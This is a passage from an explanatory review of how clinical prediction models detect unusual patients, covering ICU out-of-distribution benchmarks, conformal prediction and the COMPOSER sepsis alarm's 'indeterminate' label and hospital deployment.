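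With advice from medical professionals, the researchers withheld groups defined by sex, ethnicity, type of admission (elective or emergency) and diagnosis, including kidney failure and epilepsy. They also tried withholding newborns, though only MIMIC had enough of them. Most of the scores they tested measured the model's uncertainty, such as how close the predicted risk was to 50 per cent or how much several networks' predictions differed. Two others, an autoencoder's reconstruction error and the density under probabilistic principal component analysis (PPCA), measured rarity directly. PPCA fits a normal distribution that varies mainly along a few directions.

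In MIMIC, newborns were the only withheld group that the scores could pick out. All the scores, including the two that measured rarity directly, failed on the other groups, even though emergency patients, for example, differed significantly from the training patients on 59 per cent of the features. Two groups can differ on average and still overlap almost completely. For example, the mean heart rate might be 85 in one group and 88 in another, with a standard deviation of 15 in both. With thousands of patients the difference would be statistically significant, but heart rate alone would separate the groups with an AUROC of only about 0.56.

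The autoencoder and PPCA did best when the unfamiliar patients came from the other collection, and they also detected corrupted data. To corrupt the data, Ulmer and colleagues picked one feature at random and multiplied it by 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 in every test record. For most of the uncertainty scores, the AUROC fell further below 0.5 as the multiplier grew, even though more extreme values should be easier to notice. An AUROC below 0.5 means the models were generally more confident about the corrupted records than about the genuine ones.

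### Why confidence can rise with distance

A classifier with one input can be almost certain about a value far outside its training data, as in the earlier blood-marker example, and a data-entry error can produce such a value. Suppose a classifier trained on patients with temperatures between 35 and 41 °C sets the log-odds of death to 1.5 × (temperature − 40). If a nurse enters a normal temperature in Fahrenheit, 98.6, the log-odds are 87.9 and the predicted risk of death is 100 per cent to more than 30 decimal places.

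This classifier learned a boundary between likely deaths and likely survivors, and its confidence grows with distance from that boundary. No training patient had a temperature of 98.6 °C, so there were no training errors at that value to lower its confidence. A distance score would easily catch the error. If temperatures average 37 °C with a standard deviation of 0.8 °C, the entry is 77 standard deviations from the mean.

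The ReLU units mentioned earlier make many neural networks behave the same way. A ReLU unit outputs zero when its input is negative and otherwise passes the input through unchanged. As one measurement increases, units switch on and off at various points. Beyond the last of these, the network's log-odds follow a straight line, so the prediction approaches 0 or 100 per cent unless the line is flat.

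Training several models doesn't reliably fix the problem. Suppose a second classifier sets the log-odds equal to 1.2 × (temperature − 39.5). At 40 °C the two classifiers give risks of 50 and 65 per cent, but at 98.6 both give 100 per cent, so disagreement between them no longer signals an unfamiliar patient. One kind of ensemble did better on the corrupted records in *Trust Issues*. Its training ties each network to its own random starting point, which probably keeps the networks different enough to disagree far from the training data. It also flagged eICU patients as unfamiliar when trained on MIMIC, but failed to flag MIMIC patients when trained on eICU.

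### Scores that noticed sicker patients

Zadorozhny, Thoral and colleagues (2021), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Medical Applications*, compared six scores that learn what the training data look like instead of using model confidence. They used records of 15,753 patients from Amsterdam University Medical Centers, mostly with 56 features each. The scores were meant to safeguard a model that predicts death or return to the ICU within seven days, to help doctors decide when a patient can leave.

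One test treated patients on their last day in the ICU as familiar and the same patients on earlier days as unfamiliar, because doctors would use this model only for patients who seem ready to leave. The best score came from a normalising flow, a density method that learns an invertible transformation from the training data to a normal distribution. It separated the two groups almost perfectly when the earlier day was four or five days before discharge. In other tests, it reached an AUROC of up to 0.98 for patients on enoximone or norepinephrine, drugs that support the heart and blood pressure, and over 0.90 for patients with COVID-19. The autoencoder and PPCA reached over 0.70 for COVID-19.

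These results look far better than those in *Trust Issues*, but the tests used groups of patients that were easier to detect. A patient on norepinephrine usually has dangerously low blood pressure, which affects many of the features, whereas sex or ethnicity may hardly affect them. The scores also detected patients on ventilators. No feature directly recorded that a patient was on one, but the inputs included tidal volume, the amount of air in each breath, which staff normally read off the ventilator.

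The COVID-19 result is harder to interpret because those records came from a database that Dutch hospitals set up during the pandemic, and staff may have collected and processed them differently from the older records. The flow also had an AUROC above 0.90 for 140 patients who were only suspected of having COVID-19. These patients may have had similar lung disease, but the result would have been the same if the score had only reflected differences between the databases.

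Zadorozhny and colleagues recommend that clinicians check which features drive a patient's score, since a flag caused by a mistyped weight needs a different response from one caused by an unusual illness. To identify these features, they used SHAP, which divides a model's output among its inputs. Explaining one score took less than two seconds for the autoencoder and PPCA, but 24 to 68 seconds for the other methods.

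### Far cases and near cases

*Unmasking the Chameleons* (Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and Ciná, 2023), the largest comparison, tested 24 methods on 54,826 patients from eICU and 18,180 from MIMIC-IV, a newer version of the Boston collection. Seven methods modelled the training data directly. The other 17 used the outputs or embedding of a network already trained to predict death, and the researchers tried each on three types of network.

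Azizmalayeri and colleagues call patients from the other collection "far" cases and withheld groups from the same collection "near" cases. The table shows how well three of the methods tell unfamiliar patients from familiar ones, measured by AUROC. The Mahalanobis distance comes from the embedding of a ResNet, a network with shortcut connections between layers. Confidence is the higher of the two probabilities that a plain neural network gave to the outcomes.

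| Familiar patients | Unfamiliar patients | Autoencoder | Mahalanobis distance | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| eICU | MIMIC-IV (far) | 0.965 | 0.969 | 0.512 |
| eICU, Caucasian | Other ethnic groups (near) | 0.551 | 0.584 | 0.471 |
| eICU, over 70 | 70 or younger (near) | 0.500 | 0.516 | 0.463 |
| MIMIC-IV | eICU (far) | 0.998 | 0.997 | 0.134 |
| MIMIC-IV, first treated in the cardiovascular ICU | First treated in other units (near) | 0.794 | 0.740 | 0.660 |
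| MIMIC-IV, over 70 | 70 or younger (near) | 0.568 | 0.554 | 0.524 |

The autoencoder and the Mahalanobis distance found far cases very well, but on most near cases they did little better than chance. With a cut-off that catches 95 per cent of the unfamiliar patients, the autoencoder also flags 17.5 per cent of familiar eICU patients when the unfamiliar ones come from MIMIC-IV, and 94.3 per cent when the unfamiliar ones are simply younger.

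Confidence did worst on one of the far tests, with an AUROC of 0.134. In about 87 of 100 pairs of one familiar patient and one eICU patient, the network trained on MIMIC-IV was more confident about the eICU patient. A transformer, a type of network that weighs features against one another, raised the AUROC to 0.661, which is still poor. In a small artificial example with two inputs, the transformer's confidence fell with distance in some directions and rose in others.

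No score was best on every test. The normalising flow that had done well in Amsterdam separated MIMIC-IV patients from familiar eICU patients perfectly, but it scored only 0.318 on the test that withheld patients by their first care unit. Good results elsewhere are therefore not enough for a hospital to choose a score safely, which supports the advice of Zadorozhny and colleagues to test scores on local data.

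Near cases are hard to find partly because the groups overlap, and partly because a score that adds up evidence from many features can hide one important difference. The over-70s in eICU may be an example. The autoencoder's AUROC for them was 0.500, no better than chance. The benchmark lists age among the inputs, and if the autoencoder received it, checking that one value would have separated the over-70s from everyone else perfectly.

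Suppose, for example, that a record has 590 independent features, roughly the number in the eICU tests. For ordinary patients with normally distributed values, the squared Mahalanobis distance averages 590, with a standard deviation of about 34. A patient who is ordinary except for one value five standard deviations from the mean has an average squared distance of about 614. This increase is smaller than the standard deviation, and the AUROC for finding such patients would be only about 0.69. A doctor who looked at that value would notice it at once, so a hospital should keep simple range checks on individual values even if it also has a rarity score.

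Corrupted values gave intermediate results. When Azizmalayeri and colleagues multiplied one feature in the eICU data by 10, the autoencoder's AUROC was 0.805, and when they multiplied it by 1,000, the AUROC was 0.900. Part of the remaining shortfall may be due to values of zero, which multiplication leaves unchanged. With the larger multiplier, the AUROC for the plain network's confidence fell from 0.405 to 0.142, when it should have risen.

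### Categories and missing tests

Hospital records mix measurements with categories, such as the type of admission, but most density methods are designed for measurements. Coding three hospital units as 1, 2 and 3 implies that unit 2 lies between the others. Giving each unit its own yes-or-no column removes this false order, but then every value in those columns is exactly 0 or 1. A smooth density can improve its fit by forming ever sharper spikes at those two values, which reveals little about whether a patient is unusual.

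When Zadorozhny and colleagues used a version of their data in which 84 of the 150 features were categorical, the normalising flow did poorly at finding patients who had died in the ICU and had an autopsy. They suspect the categorical features were the cause, but there were only four such patients. Methods designed for mixed data don't always help. In the 2023 benchmark, a variational autoencoder (a version of the autoencoder that learns a probability distribution) separated MIMIC-IV patients from familiar eICU patients with an AUROC of 0.958, while a modification intended for mixed data reached only 0.567.

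In the Amsterdam data, only 4.9 per cent of patients died or returned to the ICU. Zadorozhny and colleagues warn that a score may flag such patients as unfamiliar because they are rare, even though they are the patients the model is supposed to find.

Missing tests may be the most awkward problem. Ulmer and colleagues filled gaps with the average value, a common practice that can hide unusual patients. In the earlier example of two standardised blood values with a correlation of 0.8, a patient at (+1.5, −1.5) had a squared Mahalanobis distance of 22.5, which about 1 patient in 77,000 exceeds. If the laboratory never ran the second test and the program enters the average, 0, the mismatch that made the patient so unusual disappears, and the squared distance falls to 6.25, which about 1 patient in 23 exceeds.

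Replacing a missing result with the average can also make an ordinary patient look unusual. A patient at (+2, +2) has a squared distance of 4.4, which 11 per cent of patients exceed. If the second test is missing, the same patient appears at (+2, 0), with a squared distance of 11.1, which only 0.4 per cent exceed. By contrast, a patient with no test results would have a distance of zero and look like the most typical patient.

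One remedy is to give the score the number of times staff took each measurement, which partly shows when a test is missing. Both *Trust Issues* and the 2023 benchmark did this. But Dam, de Bruin and colleagues (2025), in *ICU readmission and mortality risk prediction*, found that how often staff recorded data varied between three Dutch hospitals, probably because of local practice rather than how ill the patients were. They therefore left the counts out. Two of the hospitals also measured the same heart enzyme in different ways, so the researchers recorded only whether staff had ordered the test. This became the most influential feature in the model for Amsterdam's university hospital.

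These studies provide little evidence of how much filled-in values distort rarity scores in real records. Ulmer and colleagues did not measure this distortion, and Azizmalayeri and colleagues avoided the problem by removing every patient with a missing value in the features they used. A working system would have to score those patients, some of whom might be the most unusual in the hospital.

### Are the withheld patients the ones a model gets wrong?

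Researchers choose a withheld group because it is easy to define, and the model won't necessarily fail on it. Ulmer and colleagues measured how well their models predicted death in each withheld group, as well as whether the scores identified its patients as unusual, so their results can partly show whether models fail on such groups.

Newborns fit the theory. The scores marked them as unusual, and the ordinary network trained without them predicted their deaths with an AUROC of 0.35, worse than chance, so a flag would have been very useful. The scores did not mark Black patients in MIMIC as unusual, but this did little harm by the same measure. The networks predicted their deaths about as well as other patients', with AUROCs of about 0.85.

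Emergency patients in MIMIC are the worrying example, because the scores barely distinguished them from the training patients and the ordinary network predicted their deaths with an AUROC of only 0.74. Ulmer and colleagues warn that a hospital might have to treat several such patients before anyone realised that the model was giving confident but poor predictions. But emergency patients made up 87 per cent of the MIMIC data, so withholding them left the model with about a seventh of its usual training data. The small training set may explain the poor predictions as much as the patients' unfamiliarity does. In eICU, where emergency patients made up under 3 per cent of the data, withholding them gave an AUROC of about 0.82.

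The exchange between collections had the opposite result. The autoencoder and PPCA noticed patients from the other collection, but ordinary networks trained on either one predicted deaths in the other with an AUROC of 0.87, slightly better than at home. If a hospital had withheld predictions for every patient these scores found unusual, it would have thrown away a great many useful ones. (AUROC measures only ranking, so the predicted risks could still have been too high or too low.)

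A score's AUROC for finding a withheld group is therefore weak evidence of whether the score will prevent mistakes. The far cases may be especially misleading, because differences in how another hospital records data can be enough to separate its patients, whether or not the model works there.

### Errors among the flagged patients

Dam and colleagues tested the link between rarity and error more directly, using 44,837 patients from the three Dutch hospitals. Their models were versions of Pacmed Critical, a commercial product in use at three hospitals, which predicts whether a patient will die or return to the ICU within seven days of leaving it. Amsterdam's university hospital is entitled to royalties from the company that sells it. The researchers used an autoencoder to give each patient a rarity score, then compared the models' AUROC at different levels of that score.

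Every model did worse on patients above the 99th percentile of rarity, which supports flagging about one patient in a hundred. The pattern was less clear at lower rarity scores. The model trained at the university hospital got worse as rarity increased, while models from the other hospitals performed worse overall but stayed fairly stable. Once the researchers removed cardiac surgery patients, the models performed about equally well.

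Some of the largest errors involved patients of a familiar kind. About half the ICU patients at both the university hospital and OLVG, another Amsterdam hospital, had undergone cardiac surgery. OLVG's model predicted an average risk of 8.5 per cent for the university hospital's cardiac patients, but only 2.2 per cent died or returned to the ICU. The two hospitals' cardiac patients probably differed somewhat in their recorded features, since the model predicted an average risk of 4.7 per cent for OLVG's own. But Dam and colleagues also point to differences in surgical technique and local discharge rules. A score that compares only patients' features can't detect the problem if two hospitals have identical patients but different outcomes.

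Azizmalayeri's doctoral thesis at the University of Amsterdam, *Out-of-distribution detection for reliable medical AI* (2026), reports that models used to compare the quality of ICUs and models that predict falls both made worse predictions for OOD patients. The abstract does not give the size of either difference.

Errors in ICU comparisons can affect a hospital's reputation as well as individual patients. Suppose an ICU treats 900 ordinary patients with a 10 per cent risk of death and 100 unusual ones with a 40 per cent risk, but the model estimates the unusual patients' risk at only 20 per cent. The model predicts 110 deaths, but with average care there will be about 130. The unit appears to have 18 per cent more deaths than it should because the model underestimated the risk to its unusual patients.

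The thesis also proposes a new detection method, described in *Mitigating Overconfidence in Out-of-Distribution Detection by Capturing Extreme Activations* (2024). The method looks for extreme activations, which are the values that a network's units produce internally. The temperature example shows why these values are useful, since the log-odds of 87.9 are a sign that something is wrong, but the final probability doesn't show how extreme they are.

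Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and colleagues (2026) provide more detailed evidence in *Rethinking external validation for the target population*. They studied 10,693 people who received a new aortic valve through a catheter at five Dutch hospitals. Of these patients, 3.3 per cent died within 30 days. The researchers trained a logistic regression on data from four hospitals, tested it on the fifth, and repeated this for each hospital in turn. They also trained an autoencoder on data from the same four hospitals to measure how unusual each patient at the fifth was.

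Prediction error was markedly higher among the unusual patients at all five hospitals. At one hospital, error rose gradually with rarity and then jumped in the most unusual tenth of patients. At four hospitals, the model did worse than it had on patients from its training hospitals. Giving more weight to patients who resembled the training data shrank or eliminated this gap at three of the four, which suggests that differences between the patients explained most of it there.

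These results are encouraging for rarity scores, but the researchers mainly measured error with the Brier score, which tends to rise with the risk of death even when the predictions are as good as possible. If every patient in a group has a 3 per cent risk and the model predicts exactly that, the expected Brier score is 0.029. In a group with a 10 per cent risk, also predicted exactly, it is 0.09. If the unusual patients were sicker, their predictions would therefore have looked worse even if the model had judged their risks correctly. The normalised Brier score in the GRACE study reduced this problem.

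At two of the five hospitals, the group of unusual patients was fairly small, and Azizmalayeri and colleagues think doctors there could use the model as it is if a detector withheld predictions for those patients. At the other three, a substantial share of patients were unusual, so withholding predictions would leave many patients without one, and the researchers recommend adapting the model instead.

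## COMPOSER: a sepsis alarm that can answer "indeterminate"

Sepsis is an uncontrolled response to infection that damages the patient's own organs, and it accounts for about one in three hospital deaths in the United States. Early treatment saves lives, so many hospitals run software that checks patients' records and alerts staff when someone seems likely to develop sepsis. Most of these alerts are false, and staff who see too many false alarms stop trusting the software.

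*Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say "I don't know"* (Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues, 2021) describes COMPOSER, an alarm that tries to predict sepsis 4 to 48 hours before doctors suspect it. When a patient's record falls outside the model's "conditions for use", COMPOSER withholds the risk score and labels the case "indeterminate". The tests covered so far used old intensive-care records, but COMPOSER has also run in two working emergency departments.

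### From the record to the alert

COMPOSER makes a new prediction every hour from 34 vital signs and laboratory results and six background facts, such as the patient's age and time in hospital. It reuses the last result if staff have not repeated a test, and fills in the average if they have never done it. It also calculates each measurement's recent trend and its mean over the previous 72 hours.

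An old result may no longer describe the patient, so the first layer of the network shrinks each value according to its age:

f(δ, α) = 2 · (1 − 1 / (1 + exp(−α²δ/24)))

Here δ is the number of hours since the measurement, and α is a number the network learns for each variable. The layer multiplies a fresh result by 1. When α is 1, the layer multiplies a 12-hour-old result by 0.76 and a day-old one by 0.54. Because the values are standardised so that 0 is the average, this moves old results towards the average. With the same α, a creatinine three standard deviations above average would count as 1.6 above a day later. The layer lets the model allow for old data without learning how often staff order tests, which varies between hospitals.

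A small neural network, the encoder, then compresses the record into an embedding, which COMPOSER compares with stored examples from the training data. If the case is similar enough to them, another small network turns the embedding into a risk between 0 and 1, and COMPOSER sounds an alarm if the risk is above a threshold. The researchers set the threshold to catch 80 per cent of the septic hours in the training data. If the case is too different from the stored examples, COMPOSER labels that hour indeterminate and tries again an hour later.

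### How conformal prediction works

The comparison with stored examples uses conformal prediction, which can set a cut-off for a rarity score without assuming that the data follow any particular distribution. In its standard form, a hospital sets aside some past patients, called the calibration set, and computes the rarity score for each. It then computes the score for a new patient and counts the calibration patients who are at least as unusual. This gives a p-value:

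p = (1 + number of calibration cases at least as unusual) / (n + 1)

where n is the size of the calibration set. Suppose n is 99 and three of the calibration patients are at least as unusual as the new one. The p-value is then 4/100, or 0.04. A hospital that flags every patient with a p-value of 0.05 or less would flag this one. If 20 calibration patients had been at least as unusual, the p-value would have been 0.21 and the patient would have received a prediction.

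This works because, if the new patient and the other 99 all come from the same source, the new patient is no more likely than any of the others to be among the five most unusual. A p-value of 0.05 or less means that the new patient is among those five, so the chance of such a p-value is at most 5 per cent. Statisticians call the same-source condition exchangeability. If it holds, the 5 per cent limit applies to any rarity score and any distribution.

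The guarantee limits false flags among patients like those in the calibration set, but it does not ensure that the system catches unfamiliar patients. If a hospital replaced its rarity score with a random number, the guarantee would still hold, but the system would flag only 5 per cent of unfamiliar patients, the same rate as for familiar ones. The limit is also an average over all familiar patients. Among 1,000 of them, a system could flag 35 of the 980 with common conditions and 15 of the 20 with a rare one, and still have an overall rate of 5 per cent.

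Conformal prediction can also be applied to the model's answer instead of its input. *Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift* (2026) does this for predictions of death in intensive care. Each possible outcome's score is one minus the probability the model gave it, and the method keeps the outcomes that score at or below a threshold. With a threshold of 0.3, a patient with a 10 per cent risk of death gets the single answer "survival", while a patient with a 50 per cent risk gets no answer because both outcomes score 0.5.

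This method can miss an unfamiliar patient if the model is confident. For example, the earlier patient whose temperature was entered in Fahrenheit would get the single answer "death". COMPOSER checks the embedding before it makes a prediction, so it might catch such a mistake.

### Why COMPOSER withholds more than 5 per cent

COMPOSER stores two sets of examples, one from septic patients and one from non-septic patients. It measures how unusual a case is by comparing the directions of embeddings:

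η_i = −Σ_{j≠i} (H_i · H_j) / (‖H_i‖ ‖H_j‖)

H_i is the embedding of case i, and the sum runs over the other cases in the set. Each fraction is a cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. A case whose embedding points away from most of the others therefore gets a higher η. Because the measure ignores length, an embedding ten times as long as a typical one will pass if its direction is typical.

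COMPOSER computes a p-value against each set and withholds the risk score only if both p-values are 0.05 or less. If the stored examples were a proper calibration set, it would withhold scores for at most about 5 per cent of septic hours and 5 per cent of non-septic hours from familiar patients. But it withheld scores for 12.4 to 13.9 per cent of septic hours and 24.6 to 27.8 per cent of non-septic hours in the three intensive-care groups, one of which came from the same hospital system and years as the training data.

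The main reason is probably the way Shashikumar and colleagues chose the stored examples. They took them from the training data and kept only records that had few enough missing values and a small enough prediction error. They set those limits to give the best results on a measure that penalises missed sepsis more than false alarms. An ordinary new patient is not exchangeable with such a selected group, so the guarantee does not apply. (Their formula also leaves out both 1s. With 20 calibration cases this would raise the rate of false flags from 4.8 to 9.5 per cent, but with 1,000 it would hardly matter.)

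"Indeterminate" therefore means something closer to "unlike the records this model handles well" than to "unusual". That may make it more useful for detecting failures, since a model can do badly on a common kind of patient. Excluding records with too many gaps from the stored examples may also help COMPOSER reject patients with very few test results.

The p-value measures how often familiar patients would look this unusual. An unfamiliar patient whose embedding resembles the stored examples will also pass the check. Passing therefore does not mean that a patient is 95 per cent likely to be familiar, although the paper's description of the threshold as "95% confidence" could suggest this.

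### Results on half a million patients

The study used records of 515,720 patients from UC San Diego Health and Emory University Hospital. The researchers trained COMPOSER on about 92,000 of the San Diego patients and tested it on everyone else. The last column of the table gives the share of positive hourly predictions that were correct.

| Test group | Patients | AUROC | Positive predictions that were correct |
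|---|---|---|---|
| San Diego intensive care, same period as training | 3,406 | 0.953 | 38.0% |
| San Diego intensive care, later period | 3,596 | 0.953 | 35.5% |
| Emory intensive care | 45,812 | 0.925 | 24.3% |
| San Diego emergency, same period as training | 19,807 | 0.945 | 20.1% |
| San Diego emergency, later period | 19,945 | 0.940 | 20.8% |
| Emory emergency | 330,299 | 0.938 | 13.4% |

The researchers adapted the AUROC to how alarms work on a ward. The model raised no new alarms for six hours after each alarm, and an alarm counted as correct if it came 4 to 48 hours before sepsis began. By this measure, COMPOSER performed almost as well at Emory as in San Diego. But in Emory's emergency department, where septic hours were less common, more than six positive predictions were wrong for each correct one. Some of these may still have been useful, since about half of COMPOSER's false alarms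 involved patients who had or soon developed another serious problem, such as needing a ventilator.

The paper's main result is that COMPOSER raised 77 to 85 per cent fewer false alarms than a plain neural network. In Emory's intensive care, COMPOSER raised 0.043 false alarms per patient per hour, while the plain network raised 0.296. For a 20-bed unit, that is about 21 a day instead of 142.

This comparison does not show what the indeterminate label contributed, because the plain network was a separate model that lacked both the check and the layer that shrinks old results. To isolate the check's effect, the researchers would need to compare COMPOSER with an identical version that had the check switched off. They would also need to test whether the scores COMPOSER withheld were wrong more often than the ones it gave.

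COMPOSER answered "indeterminate" for about a quarter of the non-septic hours in intensive care, so if false alarms were spread evenly over those hours, the check would have removed about a quarter of them. The check could have cut false alarms by 85 per cent without help from the other changes only if most of them occurred in the hours it withheld. This is possible because the researchers had selected the stored examples partly for low prediction error, but the comparison with the plain network does not show whether it happened.

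The false-alarm figures are also hard to reconcile with the other results. In intensive care at Emory, 24.3 per cent of COMPOSER's positive predictions were correct, against 23.0 per cent of the plain network's. With those shares, an 85 per cent fall in false alarms would mean that correct alarms fell by about 84 per cent too. Yet COMPOSER's sensitivity there, the share of septic hours it identified, was 79 per cent, which rules out such a large loss. The study probably counted alarms differently for the two measures, so the 85 per cent figure needs some caution.

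### What a withheld score costs

Across all the groups, COMPOSER withheld scores for about 20 per cent of non-septic hours and 8 per cent of septic ones. The septic figure is lower partly because Shashikumar and colleagues gave priority to catching sepsis. They could adjust the two sets of examples separately, for instance by allowing more missing data in one than in the other.

Abstention carries a particular risk in an alarm system. When Leibig and colleagues withheld a prediction for a retinal photograph, they assumed a doctor would look at it instead. But a sepsis alarm is most valuable when nobody has noticed that the patient is getting worse. If it withholds a score and the hospital has not arranged for someone to check the patient, the patient goes unchecked, and staff may take the absence of an alarm as reassurance.

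The accuracy figures may leave out the hours that COMPOSER labelled indeterminate. COMPOSER processed over six million hours of data, but the published results add up to only about 4.9 million, and the difference is about the size of the indeterminate share. If those hours were left out, the sensitivity of 79 per cent in Emory's intensive care would fall to about 68 or 69 per cent when the indeterminate septic hours are counted as missed.

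COMPOSER tries again every hour, which reduces the harm from withholding a score, since a new blood test may be enough for the patient to pass the check. In the median group, only 1.1 per cent of septic patients had no score for any of their septic hours. In intensive care, COMPOSER raised at least one alarm for 91 to 92 per cent of septic patients. The other eight or nine in every 100 got no alarm, perhaps one of them because COMPOSER never gave a score.

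A delay may matter even if the alarm eventually comes, especially in an emergency department. At San Diego, COMPOSER's alarms preceded the antibiotic order by a median of 12.2 hours in intensive care but only 2.1 hours in the emergency department. Withholding an alarm for two hours could use up almost all of the emergency department's lead time.

Shashikumar and colleagues admit that it is unclear how staff should treat an indeterminate patient differently from one with a low score. The two have quite similar risks. If 3 per cent of hours in intensive care are septic, and COMPOSER labels 13 per cent of those and 26 per cent of the rest indeterminate, then about 1.5 per cent of the indeterminate hours are septic. At Emory, 0.9 per cent of hours with a low score were septic. Staff who investigated every indeterminate hour would have to check about 65 to find a septic one.

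The researchers suggest grouping indeterminate cases by the reason for the doubt and by the risk the model would have given. If too many test results were missing, staff could order those tests. A patient whose risk would have been high might need a different response from one whose risk would have been low.

In an interview with Physician's Weekly, Gabriel Wardi, one of the researchers, compared an "indeterminate" result to a doctor saying "I'm not sure" and waiting for more data. Unlike a doctor, though, COMPOSER can't order the test most likely to settle the question, so it depends on whatever staff happen to measure. SepsisLab, an Ohio State University system described in MLO's *A human-centered AI tool to improve sepsis management* (2024), suggests which vital signs and laboratory results would most improve an uncertain prediction.

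The "indeterminate" label may be more immediately useful for maintaining the model. *Making AI Algorithms Safer*, an article by COMPOSER's developers, proposes using the weekly or monthly share of indeterminate cases to decide when the model needs an update. If that share jumped from 20 to 35 per cent after a laboratory changed its equipment, the hospital could investigate at once, without waiting to find out which patients had sepsis.

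### The deployment in San Diego

UC San Diego Health started using COMPOSER in its two emergency departments on 7 December 2022. If a patient's score was above the threshold, a nurse who opened the patient's chart saw an alert with the main reasons for the score. The nurse could reply that there was no sign of infection, that treatment was already under way, or that they would tell a doctor immediately. The system produced about 235 alerts a month, or 1.65 per nurse, and nurses chose to tell a doctor in more than half of cases.

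*Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) compares 5,065 septic patients from the 23 months before the launch with 1,152 from the five months after it. After the launch, 9.5 per cent of septic patients died in hospital. A statistical model based on the earlier months forecast that 11.4 per cent would have died without COMPOSER. The difference is 1.9 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 0.3 to 3.5), or about 22 lives. The departments also gave the full recommended set of sepsis treatments to 53.4 per cent of patients, five percentage points more than forecast.

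More than half of the fall in mortality depends on the forecast. Mortality before the launch was 10.3 per cent, so the observed fall was only 0.8 points, or about nine deaths among the 1,152 patients. A difference that small could easily be due to chance. The forecast was higher than the earlier average partly because it allowed for the season. That is reasonable, since the months after the launch ran from December to April and patients with sepsis tend to do worse in winter. But the statistical model had data from only two earlier winters, one of them incomplete and both during the COVID-19 pandemic. The researchers adjusted for COVID-19 infection, but a forecast for five unusual months based on so little data is still uncertain.

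Besides installing the software, the hospitals spent about six months preparing for the launch, trained nurses and gave them frequent feedback afterwards. Boussina and colleagues report no other improvement programmes at the time, but they accept that the launch itself may have made staff more alert to sepsis. Both departments started using COMPOSER, so there was no comparison group from the same months. Mortality fell significantly at only one of the two hospitals, the one that mainly serves poorer patients.

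Even if COMPOSER did save 22 lives, the study could not show that the indeterminate label contributed, because the departments got the alarm and the label at the same time. The label may have helped by sparing nurses false alarms, so that they took the remaining ones seriously. Or it may have silenced some alarms that would have saved a patient, while the rest of the system made up for the loss. Either is consistent with the fall of 1.9 points. A trial could distinguish them by randomly assigning patients to COMPOSER with the check on or off.

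Patients got antibiotics sooner when the nurse responded to the alarm by saying they would tell a doctor, which is how we would expect an alarm to save lives. But nurses are more likely to call a doctor for patients who are obviously ill, and those patients would probably have received antibiotics quickly anyway, so the difference doesn't show whether the alarm helped. The study did not look at harm to patients without sepsis, such as unnecessary antibiotics.

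The study's first author, Aaron Boussina, is chief executive of Healcisio, according to one of the company's press releases. Healcisio is a UC San Diego start-up that develops sepsis software, so it has a commercial interest in the result.

### Later versions

In 2025 the San Diego group published a version that also uses doctors' notes (Shashikumar, Mohammadi and colleagues, *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system*). It keeps COMPOSER's conformal check and adds a language model for patients with risk scores between 0.5 and 0.75. The language model searches the notes for signs such as a fever or a positive blood culture, and a separate calculator uses them to rank 19 possible conditions. An alert goes off if severe sepsis is among the top five and the notes suggest a bacterial infection. Scores above 0.75 trigger an alert without this step.

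From May 2024, the researchers ran the new version without showing its alerts to staff. In 754 emergency visits, it caught the same share of septic patients as the original, about 71 per cent, while the share of alerts that were correct rose from 25 to 58 per cent. The scoring rule seems generous. An alert for a septic patient counted as correct if sepsis was among the top five conditions, but an alert for a non-septic patient counted as false only if sepsis ranked first, not if it ranked third, for example. A simpler version that estimated only the likelihood of sepsis got 36 per cent of its alerts right, which may be a better guide to what the notes add.

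The paper describes scores between 0.5 and 0.75 as highly uncertain, but the indeterminate label reflects a different kind of uncertainty, about whether the patient resembles the training data. An unfamiliar patient with a score of 0.95 would trigger an alert immediately unless the conformal check stopped it.

*Mortality and antibiotic timing in deep learning-derived surviving sepsis campaign risk groups*, a multicentre study published in 2025, used COMPOSER's scores to divide patients into those with "probable" and "possible" sepsis. The *AIVIS* project, a collaboration between UC San Diego Health and Healcisio, aims to test a system that gathers more information when its prediction is uncertain, so an indeterminate result would have a clear next step. In a separate press release, Healcisio mentions a deployment of its sepsis model at several sites.

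In 2021, Shashikumar and colleagues wrote that no machine-learning software for predicting sepsis was legally on the market in the United States. The FDA, the US regulator of medical devices, cleared a rival product, the Bayesian Health Sepsis Flagging Device, on 30 April 2026 (FDA, 2026).

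## Atypicality: testing whether unusual inputs get overconfident predictions

Many of the intensive-care studies withheld a group of patients from training and tested whether a score could identify them. *Beyond Confidence* (Yuksekgonul, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tested more directly whether predictions get worse as cases become more unusual, by ranking all of a model's test cases by rarity. Accuracy fell and overconfidence grew towards the unusual end, and the paper proposed a way to correct the stated confidence. Most of the tests used everyday photographs and ordinary text, but some used photographs of skin conditions.

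### Two kinds of atypicality

Suppose a model gives a mole a 55 per cent chance of being benign. The mole may be of a familiar kind that is benign about half the time, or the model may have seen almost nothing like it. The confidence is 55 per cent either way, so Yuksekgonul and colleagues add a rarity score, which they call input atypicality:

a_X(x) = −max_y log P(X = x | Y = y)

Here x is the input, y ranges over the possible classes, and P(X = x | Y = y) is the density of class y at x. The formula takes the class with the highest density at x and measures how low even that density is. The familiar but ambiguous mole gets a low value and the strange one a high value.

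Class atypicality measures how rare a class is:

a_Y(y) = −log P(Y = y)

The natural estimate of P(Y = y) is the class's share of the training data. In the skin photographs, 10,886 of 16,577 images belong to the "inflammatory" class, so its atypicality is 0.42. A class with 3 per cent of the images would have an atypicality of 3.5.

Input atypicality doesn't depend on how common the class is. A textbook case of a rare disease therefore has low input atypicality and high class atypicality, while a heart attack that causes only hiccups has the reverse. Class atypicality is hard to use on a new patient because the true class isn't known yet. Using the predicted class instead gives a falsely low value if the model mistakes a rare disease for a common one.

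To estimate input atypicality, the researchers pass the training images through the finished network and take the embedding from the layer just before the output. They compute the average embedding of each class and one covariance matrix shared by all classes, then treat each class as a normal distribution. Apart from a constant, the result is half the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class:

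a_X(x) = ½ min_y (h − μ_y)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_y) + constant

where h is the embedding of x and μ_y is the average embedding of class y. For ranking patients, then, input atypicality is a familiar distance score under another name. It needs no retraining, and a hospital could add it to an existing model if it had access to the embeddings.

### Sorting the test cases

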